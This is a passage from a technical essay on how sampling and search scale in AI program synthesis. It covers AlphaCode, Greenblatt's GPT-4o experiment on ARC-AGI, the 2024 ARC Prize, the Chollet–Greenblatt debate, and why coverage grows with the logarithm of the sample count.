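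| 1,000,000 | 34.2% | 40 |

The first two tenfold increases each added more than 5 points. The last added 2.4 points, or about three problems. To gain those three, the system wrote about 105 million additional programs across the whole set, while the first increase added six problems with about one million. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because the tests accept some programs that would be too slow in a real contest.

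Three problems are too few to establish that the curve was levelling off. But the same model without clustering also gained less with each step (7.0, 4.3 and 3.6 points), and so did a model with 9 billion parameters. Li and colleagues found that coverage, which is measured with no limit on submissions, kept rising by about the same amount for each tenfold increase. Gains shrank only under the limit of ten submissions, so the search was still finding correct programs at a steady rate, but the system was getting worse at selecting them.

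The benefit of more samples depended on how programs were selected. For a smaller model with a billion parameters, clustering made no difference to the score with a thousand samples, but raised it from 24.2% to 28.4% with a million. When neither clustering nor the sample tests were used to select programs, more sampling didn't help, because ten programs chosen at random from a million are no better than ten chosen from a thousand.

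Li and colleagues also trained the billion-parameter model in different ways, so better training can be compared with more search. A version trained only on contest problems, without pre-training, solved 10.5% of the problems with 100,000 samples. The pre-trained version solved 12.4% with a thousand, so pre-training helped more than a hundredfold increase in samples. The improvements to fine-tuning, together with the random tags, helped somewhat more than a tenfold increase. The model solved 21.5% with 100,000 samples when it had these changes, but only 19.6% with a million samples when it didn't.

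Simplifying the problem description had a similar effect, raising the share of correct samples from 3.0% to 15.7% on selected problems. The model had been failing partly because it misunderstood the task, and the simpler description helped as much as drawing five times as many samples.

Engineering also made a large difference to the compute needed per sample. The billion-parameter model produced 4.74 samples per second on one of Google's AI chips, while a version with a more conventional design produced 0.37 and was about as accurate. A single chip would take about two and a half days to produce a million samples with the first design and a month with the second. This thirteenfold speedup is enough for roughly one step in the table with the same compute.

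### Why a steeper curve saves so many samples

Researchers call scaling log-linear when the success rate rises by about the same number of points each time the number of samples is multiplied by a fixed factor. Li and colleagues observed that larger models' curves of solve rate against number of samples started higher and were steeper. They pointed out that a steeper curve lets a model reach the same solve rate with exponentially fewer samples.

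To see why, suppose that a model solves *b* more points of the problems for each tenfold increase in samples. Raising its score by *d* points then takes *d*/*b* tenfold increases, so the number of samples grows by a factor of

10^(*d*/*b*).

If a model gains 5 points per tenfold increase in samples, a 20-point improvement takes 10,000 times as many samples. If it gains 10 points, the same improvement takes only 100 times as many. For a 40-point improvement, the factors are 100 million and 10,000. Doubling the slope replaces the factor with its square root, so larger improvements see a greater reduction in the samples required.

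From a thousand samples to a million, AlphaCode gained an average of only 4.4 percentage points per tenfold increase in samples. At that rate, solving half of the validation problems would have taken about 4 billion samples per problem, and at the rate of the last tenfold increase, it would have taken about 4 trillion. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the costs "quickly become prohibitive" and recommend improving the model as an effective way to counter this.

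Larger models use more compute per sample, which offsets part of their benefit. When Li and colleagues held total sampling compute fixed, smaller models did better when that total was small and larger models did better when it was large. The best model size therefore grows with the compute available for search. AlphaCode's solve rate rose log-linearly with training compute as well as sampling compute, so each further gain required multiplying the compute.

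### AlphaCode 2

Less than two years later, Google DeepMind tested how much a better model would help. The *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a system with much the same stages as the first version, which draws up to a million samples, filters them with the sample tests, clusters the rest and submits at most ten. But the new system generates its samples with Gemini Pro, a far more capable general language model, fine-tuned in several versions to make the samples more varied. Another fine-tuned copy of Gemini Pro estimates how likely each program is to be correct, and the system uses this score to choose which program to submit from each cluster.

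On 77 problems from 12 recent Codeforces contests, AlphaCode 2 solved 43%, while the original AlphaCode solved 25%. Google DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode 2 did better than 85% of participants in those contests, and the original better than 46%. AlphaCode 2's success rate still rose roughly log-linearly with the number of samples, but it needed only about 100 samples per problem to match AlphaCode's performance with a million.

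That is 10,000 times fewer samples, equivalent to having about 13 more bits of information about the solution than the earlier model had. At the rate Knoop and Chollet estimate, falling compute prices alone would have taken twenty years to make the original search 10,000 times cheaper.

Most of the reduction in samples must have come from the model that writes the programs, not from better selection. About 5% of AlphaCode 2's programs pass the example tests, so 100 programs leave five on average, and the system can submit all of them. Clustering and scoring make little difference unless there are many more candidates than allowed submissions.

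The saving in computation is harder to work out because Google DeepMind published neither the size of Gemini Pro nor the computation used per sample. If each sample took a hundred times as much computation as one of AlphaCode's, the saving would be a hundredfold. Training Gemini also took a lot of computation, although Google used the model for many other things. There is some doubt about the comparison itself, too. Li and colleagues made sure that all of AlphaCode's training data was older than its test problems. The AlphaCode 2 report says only that the contests were recent and doesn't give the cut-off date of Gemini's training data. If that data included some of the solutions, part of the apparent improvement would come from memorization.

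More search still helped the better model. Going from 100 samples to a million raised AlphaCode 2's score from about 25% to 43%, or by about 14 problems. It gained an average of 4.5 percentage points per tenfold increase, almost the same as AlphaCode's 4.4 on its validation set. The comparison is rough because the two sets of problems differ, but it suggests that the new model mainly raised the curve without making it much steeper. AlphaCode 2 could solve about as many problems with a small search as AlphaCode could with a huge one, and it used a huge search to solve harder problems.

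The result is mixed for Sutton's argument. Learning improved the system far more than search did, and it also relied on large amounts of computation. But search needed 10,000 times as many samples to gain another 18 points, which is an inefficient use of compute. Google DeepMind wrote that AlphaCode 2 needed a lot of trial and error and was still "too costly to operate at scale". The system also relied heavily on being able to filter out bad programs. When people specified additional properties for the filter to check, its estimated ranking rose above the 90th percentile.

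### Would longer programs need 10⁶⁰ samples?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had doubted from the start that this kind of search could extend to longer programs. In *A short comment on AlphaCode* (2022), he called the system astonishing but saw in it "a substantial component of monkeys typing Hamlet". He wrote that DeepMind had trained the model remarkably well, but that it still needed to generate a lot of programs.

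Davis concluded that AlphaCode depended completely on the sample tests. Human competitors could usually manage without them, Davis argued, but AlphaCode's success rate would fall by a factor of about 100. The selection results support the general point, since drawing more samples had no effect when Li and colleagues removed the filter.

The other consequence was that the number of samples needed probably grows exponentially with program length. AlphaCode needed a million samples to solve 34% of problems whose solutions had about 20 lines. Davis estimated that a 200-line program, a standard assignment in a second-year computer science course, "might well require" 10⁶⁰ samples, but added that nobody could be sure without testing it. A computer that had checked a trillion programs a second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10³⁰.

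The figure follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that one program in a million is correct, that it has 20 lines, and that the model has the same chance *p* of getting each line right. Then

*p*²⁰ = 10⁻⁶, so *p* ≈ 0.5.

The model gets each line right about half the time (*p* ≈ 0.5). The chance of getting 200 lines right is *p*²⁰⁰ ≈ (10⁻⁶)¹⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁰, so the search takes about 10⁶⁰ samples on average.

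The calculation is correct if *p* stays at 50%, but better training raises *p*. In these terms, AlphaCode 2 needed 100 samples where AlphaCode needed a million, which corresponds to a *p* of about 79%. Higher values change the result dramatically:

| Chance of getting each line right | Average samples for 20 lines | Average samples for 200 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (AlphaCode) | 1 million | 10⁶⁰ |
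| 79% (AlphaCode 2) | 100 | 10²⁰ |
| 90% | 8 | 1.4 billion |
| 99% | 1.2 | 7.5 |

In 22 months, the estimate by Davis's own method fell from 10⁶⁰ samples to 10²⁰. That was still far too many, but if a model gets each line right 99% of the time, a single attempt at a 200-line program succeeds about 13% of the time. As in the small languages, the number of samples needed still grows exponentially with program length, and training changes only the rate. Even at 99% per line, a 2,000-line program would take more than 500 million samples.

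The model of independent, equally difficult lines is also crude. AlphaCode solved 21.0% of the validation problems with a thousand samples, so most of the problems it solved needed far fewer than a million. This means *p* was higher than 50% for a typical solved problem. For the two thirds of problems that AlphaCode never solved, *p* may have been lower.

Some lines also contribute more to the difficulty than others. Li and colleagues describe the step from understanding a contest problem to finding an efficient algorithm as a great leap. Suppose that a 20-line solution depends on one unlikely idea and that, once the model has the idea, it gets each line right 98% of the time. If one program in a million is correct, the model has the idea in about one sample in 670,000. A 200-line program based on the same single idea would then take about 38 million samples, not 10⁶⁰. But if the program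 needs ten such ideas, each with its own 20 lines, it would again take 10⁶⁰ samples.

Early experiments suggest that combining several requirements is hard for a model. Austin and colleagues found that their model did worst on tasks with multiple constraints or hidden sub-steps. For example, when asked for the largest difference between the number of zeros and ones in any part of a string, it counted the zeros and ones correctly but didn't check every part. Chen and colleagues reported that Codex had difficulty with descriptions of long chains of operations.

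A programmer can avoid much of this growth by dividing the work. If a 200-line program consists of ten 20-line functions, each with its own tests, AlphaCode's million samples per function add up to ten million. The sample counts are added instead of multiplied, as happened when synthesizers split programs into cases. A person or model has to choose the right functions and write tests for them, which contest organizers don't do.

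Models have kept improving since Davis wrote. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the evaluation organization METR, that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. Current models can also run and correct their code as they work, so they don't have to get every line right in a single sample.

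## Thousands of programs per ARC puzzle in 2024, and the dispute over what it showed

ARC puzzles stayed difficult for language models longer than short coding problems did. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 9% of the public evaluation puzzles when it had one attempt to write the answer grid directly, according to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. In June 2024, François Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize, a yearly competition that offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85%. The same month, Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, tried a method close to AlphaCode's. He had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle and used the example pairs to choose among them.

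### Greenblatt's experiment

In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt (2024) describes extensive work on the prompt before any search began. GPT-4o could not read the colours from an image of a grid larger than 12 by 12, and it often described shapes that weren't there. Greenblatt therefore added text versions of each grid with spreadsheet-style coordinates, lists of connected shapes, and a list of the cells that changed between input and output. He also wrote by hand several worked examples of how to reason from a puzzle to a program, using one set for puzzles in which the grid changes size and another for the rest.

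GPT-4o then wrote about 5,000 programs per puzzle, and Greenblatt ran each one on the example pairs. If fewer than 32 programs fitted all the pairs, he picked the 12 failed programs whose outputs were closest to the correct grids. He showed GPT-4o each program's output next to the correct grids and asked it to fix the program. This step, called revision or refinement, used about 3,000 more samples per puzzle, most of them on the programs that had come closest. Finally, he took the programs that fitted every example, ran them on the test input, and submitted the three grids they produced most often.

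The system solved 50% of 100 randomly chosen puzzles from the public evaluation set, with a standard error of 5 points. Under the newer limit of two guesses, it would have solved 48%. Greenblatt also tested it on 100 easier puzzles from the training set that he had not used for development, and it solved 72%, compared with 85% for paid online workers. The work took six days and about $40,000 in OpenAI fees, including the trial runs.

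Greenblatt reported the score at each stage:

| Version | Programs per puzzle | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| Four prompts together | 5,120 | 37% |
| Four prompts together, with revision | about 8,160 | 50% |

With the best prompt, each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 points, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. This rate depends on how widely the puzzles vary in difficulty for the model. It is roughly twice AlphaCode's rate on contest problems, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

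From the fitted curves, Greenblatt estimated that the best prompt needed about 4,100 programs to reach 37%, and that the first prompt would have needed 43,000. To reach 50% without revision, the best prompt would have needed about 100,000 programs and the first prompt 1.5 million. A better description of the grids therefore helped at least as much as a tenfold increase in the number of programs, and 3,000 revisions helped as much as about 95,000 fresh samples.

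Revision raised the share of puzzles solved from 37% to 50% by fixing about a fifth of those that sampling had failed to solve. AlphaCode discarded failed programs, but Greenblatt's system, like the Probe synthesizer of 2020, made use of the ones that were nearly right. This is possible because the number of wrong cells in an ARC output grid shows how close a program came.

If revision keeps fixing a fifth of the failures, sampling alone must solve 62.5% of the puzzles for the total to reach 70%, since a fifth of the remaining 37.5% is 7.5%. Going from 37% to 62.5% at 3 points per doubling takes eight or nine doublings, or between one and two million programs per puzzle. Greenblatt estimated about 2 million. He called the assumption about revision dubious and expected the straight line to fail within ten more doublings, so this estimate is near the limit of what the data can support.

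### A second test on less exposed puzzles

Greenblatt claimed the state of the art in his title, but readers soon objected that the best earlier system had scored 52% on ARC's public puzzles, slightly more than his, though only 34% on the private ones. Greenblatt agreed, and wrote that he would not have made the claim if he had known. GPT-4o might also have seen some of the answers in training, because the public puzzles and their answers are on the code-sharing site GitHub, and OpenAI trains its models on data from GitHub.

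ARC Prize then tested the system on a new set of 100 "semi-private" puzzles. It had not published these, although a company whose model someone tests on them could in principle keep a copy. ARC Prize compared several systems on both sets:

| System | Public evaluation set | Semi-private set |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's system | 42% | 43% |
| icecuber's search from 2020 | 39% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answering directly | 21% | 14% |
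| GPT-4o, answering directly | 9% | 5% |

Greenblatt's score didn't fall on the unpublished puzzles, so memorized answers probably don't explain it. The 42% and 43% scores are lower than the original 50%, but this version used only 2,048 programs per puzzle, according to Knoop and Chollet, and had two guesses instead of three.

The hand-built search's score fell by more than half. In a later paper on ARC, a group at Cornell pointed out that its designer had looked at the public evaluation puzzles while choosing the operations. On puzzles that nobody had used for development, a trained model using a general-purpose language solved two and a half times as many as the hand-built search, which used a language an expert had made for ARC.

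The comparison is unfair in one respect. Greenblatt acknowledged using over a thousand times as much compute per problem as earlier work, and said the earlier methods might also have improved with more. For the 2020 search, the gain would probably have been small, since a thousand times the compute would have let it search chains only about 1.4 functions longer. ARC Prize has said different things about brute-force search. When it opened the public leaderboard, it wrote that anyone with a data centre could solve ARC by brute force over a hand-built language, without great expense. Its later report, *ARC Prize 2024*, concludes that brute force alone can't reach complex programs, because of combinatorial explosion.

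GPT-4o's rise from 5% to 43% is impressive, but search wasn't the only cause. The model was also writing code instead of grids, had worked examples to imitate, and could correct its mistakes. One reader therefore called the result a "human-AI system". Greenblatt replied that most of the human effort went into compensating for GPT-4o's poor vision, and that people don't usually deny a worker credit for a task because someone else provided training and tools. The prompt comparisons partly support both views. Better prompts added only 5 points at 1,024 programs, but even the first prompt contained hand-written reasoning, and Greenblatt had no figures for performance without it.

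### Writing a program or drawing the answer

An ARC solver can use induction, which means finding a rule and then applying it, or transduction, which means predicting the output grid directly. Induction on ARC usually involves program synthesis. In the Cornell-led paper *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches while changing as little else as possible. They trained two versions of the same language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on the same problems. One version learned to write Python programs and the other to write grids.

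ARC supplies only 400 training puzzles, so the researchers had to make more. They wrote Python solutions to 100 of them by hand, each with a second program that generates suitable input grids. A larger language model then combined and altered these programs to produce at least 100,000 new problems. In one comparison on the 400 public evaluation puzzles, the model that writes programs solved 18.8% with 2,048 samples per puzzle, and the model that predicts the output grid directly solved 15.3%.

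The two models had similar scores, but each failed most of the puzzles the other solved. Any two neural networks will disagree to some extent, so Li, Hu and colleagues trained many copies of each from different random starting points. Models that wrote programs tended to solve the same puzzles as one another, as did models that predicted the grid directly. Writing programs worked better for counting, exact computation, and combining several ideas. Direct prediction worked better for perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical.

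The two are also easy to combine, because programs, unlike predicted grids, can be tested on the examples. The combined system tries programs first and uses the grid writer only when no program fits. It solved 26.5% of the puzzles.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the divide. A correct program computes the rule itself, so its output is exactly right however many steps it takes. A neural network that predicts the grid computes an approximation fitted to its training data, and small errors build up over successive operations. This would explain why programs do better on puzzles that combine ideas. If the explanation is right, programs should have no such advantage where the rule is perceptual and hard to state in code. Li, Hu and colleagues found the difference puzzling in theory, since both kinds of model should converge on the same answers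 with unlimited training data.

Their experiments on scaling bear more directly on Sutton's argument. Adding hand-written seeds soon stopped helping, but results kept improving as they generated more synthetic problems from the seeds. Li, Hu and colleagues suspect that each seed introduces a few basic concepts, and that a hundred or so seeds cover nearly all the ones that matter. Beyond that point the method could use more compute without needing more human work. People still had to supply the starting knowledge, including a Python library with routines for finding objects and detecting symmetries, though the model could also write code that didn't use the library, whereas a DSL would have limited it to the operations provided.

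The solve rate also rose almost steadily with more samples at test time. About 9% of the programs that fitted the examples gave the wrong answer on the test grid, and a majority vote could remove about half of these errors. Selecting a correct program was therefore much less of a problem here than in AlphaCode's contests, where many wrong programs passed the sample tests.

The quality of the training data mattered at least as much as the number of samples. When a stronger model, GPT-4, wrote the descriptions of the synthetic problems, the program writer's score rose from 11.1% to 18.8% with no change in the number of samples. The grid writer gained less than 2 points.

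Li, Hu and colleagues then enlarged the training set to 400,000 problems and drew 20,000 programs per puzzle. The program writer alone now solved 38%. The grid writer, with extra training on each puzzle, solved 43%, and the two together solved 56.75%, close to the 60.2% that an average person scores on the same puzzles. But this version needed more compute than the competition allowed. With fewer than 400 programs per puzzle, the program writer's score fell to 14% on the public puzzles and 4% on the private ones. The grid writer, which doesn't depend on a large search, still solved 18% of the private puzzles.

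### How the 2024 competition ended

The competition closed in November 2024 after 1,430 teams had submitted 17,789 entries. Nobody reached 85%. *ARC Prize 2024* reports that the best score on the private puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5% during the year, more than in the previous four years combined. The competition ran each entry for up to 12 hours on a single older graphics chip with no internet access, so entries could not use models like GPT-4o. A separate public leaderboard allowed them, with a spending limit of $10,000 per entry, about a thousand times what a competition entry could use.

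Most of the progress in the main competition came from test-time training. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after its developers train it, but here the system briefly trains the model again for each new puzzle, using that puzzle's example pairs and altered copies of them, such as rotated ones. The adjusted model then predicts the output grid. MindsAI, a team led by Jack Cole, had pioneered this for ARC in 2023, and its system got the 55.5%. MindsAI chose not to publish its code, so first prize went to the ARChitects, a team that used the same idea and scored 53.5%.

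A team at MIT led by Ekin Akyürek found that test-time training made a model up to six times as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning did, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). *ARC Prize 2024* adds that no system that predicted grids without such training scored above 11%. That limit seems too low, since Li, Hu and colleagues' small grid-predicting model reached 18% on the private puzzles without it. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), which presents test-time fine-tuning as its own proposal, counts both groups' results as confirmation of it.

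In Sutton's terms, test-time training is learning rather than search. It uses test-time compute to improve the model's one best guess, whereas Greenblatt used it to check thousands of guesses. Test-time training and program search work well together. Akyürek's team scored 47.1% on the public puzzles with its own models and 61.9% after adding two from Li, Hu and colleagues, one that writes programs and one that writes grids. Li, Hu and colleagues conclude that even sophisticated test-time training can't fully replace program synthesis. The comparison doesn't quite prove this, because some of the gain may have come from the grid writer.

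In 2024, the best brute-force search over a hand-built language, by Agnis Liukis, reached 40% on the private puzzles, about the same as search guided by a language model. *ARC Prize 2024* therefore concluded that guided search did "not currently decisively beat" brute force. But by then competitors had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles over the years, and each score revealed a little about the puzzles. ARC Prize reported only one brute-force result on the semi-private puzzles, where designers had no such feedback, and that was icecuber's 17%.

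Jeremy Berman's system got the best score on the public leaderboard. It had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write programs, kept the ones that did best on the examples, and asked the model to improve them over several rounds. ARC Prize reports that it solved 53.6% of the semi-private puzzles with at most 500 programs per puzzle. At 3 points per doubling, Greenblatt's system would have needed nearly 24,000 programs for the same score. Berman's system needed fewer because it tried better programs. It had a better model and used revision more thoroughly, but we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

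The top scores on the two leaderboards were within 2 points of each other, despite the thousandfold difference in compute. *ARC Prize 2024* takes this as a sign that better algorithms matter a great deal and that ARC may not require massive compute. It also estimates that Greenblatt's approach could reach 85% with about 100 million programs per puzzle, at a cost of several million dollars for 100 puzzles. The slope of Greenblatt's curve gives a similar figure, since going from 43% to 85% at 3 points per doubling takes 14 doublings, from 2,048 programs to about 34 million.

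As in 2020, the entries solved many more puzzles together than individually. A large ensemble of the competition's low-compute systems could solve 81% of the private puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

### Was it the search or the model?

Chollet set out his position before Greenblatt's results appeared, in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. He argued that a language model is a very large memory of small programs. It can retrieve and apply a suitable program for a familiar task, but it can't assemble a new one for an unfamiliar task, and making the model larger only adds to what it can retrieve. Program search, by contrast, can find a rule from two or three examples, he said, but it needs enormous amounts of compute because the number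 of possible programs grows combinatorially. He proposed building a system around program search and using deep learning to guide it.

Greenblatt thought his results contradicted part of this. He listed three claims that can't all be true:

- Solving half of these puzzles requires at least a little learning about each puzzle while working on it.
- Choosing among about 6,000 programs doesn't count as learning.
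- Current language models never learn while they are working on a task.

Greenblatt accepted the first two and rejected the third. He argued that the learning can't happen in the selection step, because choosing the best of 6,000 random Python programs would fail. GPT-4o must already have done nearly all the work of finding the program when it read the examples and wrote its attempts.

The arithmetic of guided search supports him on this. Drawing 8,000 samples makes up for only about 13 missing bits of information about the solution, which is less than two characters of program text. GPT-4o had to supply the rest, and it must have used the examples to do so, or it would have written much the same collection of programs for every puzzle.

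Chollet largely accepted this. In a statement that a reader quoted in the discussion under Greenblatt's post, he wrote that anyone who generates many programs, runs them, and keeps those that work is doing program synthesis, also known as discrete program search. He described combinatorial explosion as the main problem with such a search, and said the best remedy is to use a deep learning model to suggest where in program space to look. A language model that samples programs can do this, so on this view Greenblatt had built an example of what Chollet had been recommending. During the interview, Patel had described an early version of the experiment and asked whether it was legitimate to add a code interpreter to a language model. Chollet called it "great". He would have considered it cheating to train a model on millions of generated puzzles in the hope that some would match the test.

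He compared the method to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players by using a neural network to propose promising moves and a conventional search to look ahead from them. Chollet called both AlphaGo and a language model with a code interpreter "neurosymbolic", meaning that they combine a neural network with explicit symbols and rules, and said that these definitions were universally accepted. The reader who quoted him concluded that it would be unfair to cite Greenblatt's result as proof that scale is all you need.

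Greenblatt did not object to the definition but thought it left the claim with little content. If any system that runs Python counts as neurosymbolic, he argued, it isn't very interesting to say that neurosymbolic methods are necessary. He pointed out that human programmers are also much worse at their jobs without a Python interpreter, and nobody concludes that evolution failed to produce intelligent programmers. One reader replied that the claim does have content, since a language model that scored highly on ARC by writing out the answers directly would refute it. Another asked whether AlphaGo's neural network on its own, which plays at a professional level without search, was neurosymbolic.

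The reply about refutation is good as long as the terms stay fixed. But Chollet also told Patel that test-time training is "effectively a form of program synthesis", because it assembles building blocks stored in the model into a pattern that fits the task. He described a spectrum from test-time training, which has millions of building blocks and very shallow search, to hand-built languages, which have one or two hundred operations and very deep search. The spectrum is useful for comparing the methods, but if training a network to draw grids is also program synthesis, then nearly every system that has done well on ARC confirms Chollet's view, and it is hard to say what would count against it.

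Greenblatt's system doesn't satisfy a more specific version of Chollet's proposal. Chollet wanted a search that builds a program step by step, with one model suggesting the next step and perhaps another judging whether to go on or turn back, which is much closer to how AlphaGo plays. In Greenblatt's system, GPT-4o wrote whole programs, and the search influenced what it wrote only in one round of revision.

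Knoop and Chollet made the case for this combination in October 2024. Knoop used Greenblatt's curve as an argument against sampling. He wrote that brute force always produces an exponential cost curve, which rules it out for practical systems, even if a large enough data centre could beat ARC that way. People solve a puzzle by seeing two or three possible rules and checking them, rather than by testing millions of programs. Chollet gave the example of a chess player, who uses experience to choose the few possible moves worth calculating.

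They suggested two ways to give a search this kind of intuition. In one, a neural network maps grids so that those a few operations apart lie close together. A line from the input grid to the output grid would then pass near the intermediate grids, roughly outlining the program. In the other, the network maps the programs themselves. Both would quickly give the search approximate directions, much as a Paris metro map shows a traveller roughly which way to go before they work out the exact connections.

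Greenblatt's data partly supports Knoop's complaint. Each additional 3 points required doubling the samples, while the improvements to the prompts and the revision step took far less compute. But "brute force" is a misleading name for a search in which the model has already supplied all but 13 bits of the answer. A blind search has to try exponentially more programs as the programs get longer, whereas Greenblatt's search needed exponentially more samples on puzzles where GPT-4o's first guesses were poor. A better model would need fewer samples on those puzzles.

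### What each side would predict

Both sides agreed that GPT-4o did badly on ARC without search and that search guided by a weak model would also fail, so Greenblatt's 50% result can't settle the argument. Their views imply different predictions about later models.

Greenblatt expected ARC to be one of many benchmarks that "just gets solved by scale". He gave an 80% chance that the next generation of models would substantially improve results on ARC. He gave a 60% chance that his own method would outperform the typical online worker if the next generation were much better at understanding images, and a 30% chance that it would reach 85%. He also gave a 70% chance that three top engineers with a year, $10 million of compute and access to GPT-4o for further training could beat the typical worker for less than $100 per puzzle.

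Chollet told Patel that he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% within a year, and that if one did, he would want to know how. He said he would change his mind about language models if he saw many cases of them adapting to tasks truly new to them. In October, Knoop predicted that the solution would come from an outsider, not a company training massive models, and thought a model with 7 billion parameters and fewer than 10,000 lines of code could do it.

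That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times the compute. Chollet, writing for ARC Prize, interpreted o3's method as program search guided by deep learning, with programs in natural language. Greenblatt judged his own earlier forecasts reasonable, though a little too cautious about AI progress. Knoop's forecast of an outsider with a small model had not come true. Each side could still interpret the result in line with its own view of the deeper question.

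A cleaner test needs puzzles that are certainly new to the model, which is hard to confirm because companies usually keep their training data secret. Ouellette (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, avoided this problem by training every main competitor from scratch on known data. The training set had 14 kinds of task, made by combining simple operations such as recolouring, flipping and shifting a grid. The test had seven kinds, which combined the same operations in new ways, sometimes in longer programs than any in the training set. Each system had three minutes per puzzle.

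One of the methods compared was close to what Chollet had proposed. A small network suggests the next instruction, the computer runs it, and the network receives the resulting grid before suggesting another. The search keeps a list of all the partial programs and always extends the most probable one. The main alternative was the test-time training system that had won second place in the 2024 competition, run without its usual pretrained model or the altered copies of puzzles that might have given away the test tasks. The step-by-step search was better than every other method tested at combining known operations in new ways. Ouellette concludes that test-time training succeeds on ARC mainly by drawing out knowledge that the model already has but fails to use, and suspects that earlier claims to the contrary rest on contaminated data.

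This supports Chollet's view of where new combinations come from, but the test conditions also suited his view, since the search used a hand-built language of a few dozen operations that was certain to contain the solutions. The rival model had half a billion parameters and was trained only on these puzzles. Greenblatt's forecasts were about models hundreds of times larger, trained on much of what people have written. Nobody outside the companies that build those models can say with confidence which puzzles are new to them.

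## Why success rises with the logarithm of samples, and what stops it

AlphaCode's coverage and Greenblatt's solve rate on ARC both rose by roughly the same number of points each time the sample count grew by a fixed factor. Researchers soon found the same pattern in mathematics and software repair. The pattern comes mainly from how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

### From one task to many

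As in guided search, *k* samples solve a task with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the chance that a single sample is correct. If *p* is 1/32,768, a thousand samples have a 3% chance of solving the task, ten thousand have 26%, and a hundred thousand have 95%. Nearly all of the rise happens as *k* passes 1/*p*, so doubling the samples doesn't give a steady gain on a single task.

The steady gain appears when we average over many tasks. We can measure a task's difficulty as log₂(1/*p*), the number of bits the model lacks. The task above has a difficulty of 15 bits, and each doubling of the samples makes up for one bit. If the tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 30 bits of difficulty, each doubling solves about another 3.3% of them, or one thirtieth.

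The exact calculation gives the same result. The chance that the *k*-th sample is the first correct one is *p*(1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹, and its average over these tasks is about 1/(20.8*k*), so the hundredth sample adds a hundredth as much as the first. Adding up these contributions gives a coverage of about (log₂ *k* + 0.83)/30 for *k* from ten to a hundred million.

Other sets of tasks give very different curves, although the formula for each task is the same:

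| Samples per task | All tasks at 15 bits | Tasks evenly from 0 to 30 bits | 60% evenly from 0 to 15 bits, 40% with *p* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03% | 14% | 17% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 25% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 36% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 26% | 47% | 55% |
| 100,000 | 95% | 58% | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 69% | 60% |

In the last column, the results up to a thousand samples form a straight line, rising 13 points per tenfold increase in samples. Extending that line to a million samples would give 82%, but the true figure is 60%, because no amount of sampling solves the other tasks. Up to a thousand samples, this set of tasks looks more promising than the one in the middle column, where every task is solvable.

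Log-linear growth therefore reflects how the difficulty of a set of tasks is distributed for a particular model, and is not a law of search. Greenblatt's 3 points per doubling means that, over the range he tried, about 3% of his puzzles fell within each one-bit interval of difficulty for GPT-4o. Different puzzles would have changed the slope even with the same model and search.

It is also a mistake to put a model's average success rate into the formula for a single task. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes a Llama 3 model that solves a mathematics problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. Ten tries actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

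### What 10,000 samples bought

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues measured such curves on five sets of problems: grade-school math word problems (GSM8K), harder math word problems (MATH), formal proofs in the language Lean, programming contest problems from AlphaCode's dataset, and real issues from GitHub projects (SWE-bench Lite). For the first four sets, they drew 10,000 samples per problem from each of two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In SWE-bench Lite, one sample is a whole session of reading and editing files, so they drew only 250 per issue, using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct.

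Coverage rose on all five. DeepSeek's model resolved 15.9% of the software issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time resolved 43% with one attempt. Some weaker models gained even more in relative terms. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on the contest problems, and Pythia-160M, with only 160 million parameters, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. Some of the MATH successes were probably lucky guesses, since only the final answer counted. Guessing works much less well for programs that have to pass a set of tests, and none of the eight Pythia models solved any contest problems in 10,000 samples. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training included too little code.

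Plotted against the logarithm of the number of samples, the coverage curves of models from the same family had nearly the same shape but were shifted sideways. A better model needed fewer samples by about the same factor, whatever the level of coverage. It was as if better training had reduced the information that sampling had to find by the same number of bits for every task. AlphaCode 2 fits this pattern, since its curve was higher than AlphaCode's but about equally steep.

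Drawing more samples was sometimes a better use of money or computation than switching to a better model. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model resolved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 26.7% for $51. With the same computation, the smaller Llama model had higher coverage than the larger one on all three mathematics sets, but the larger model was almost always better on the contest problems.

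### Power laws and the hardest tasks

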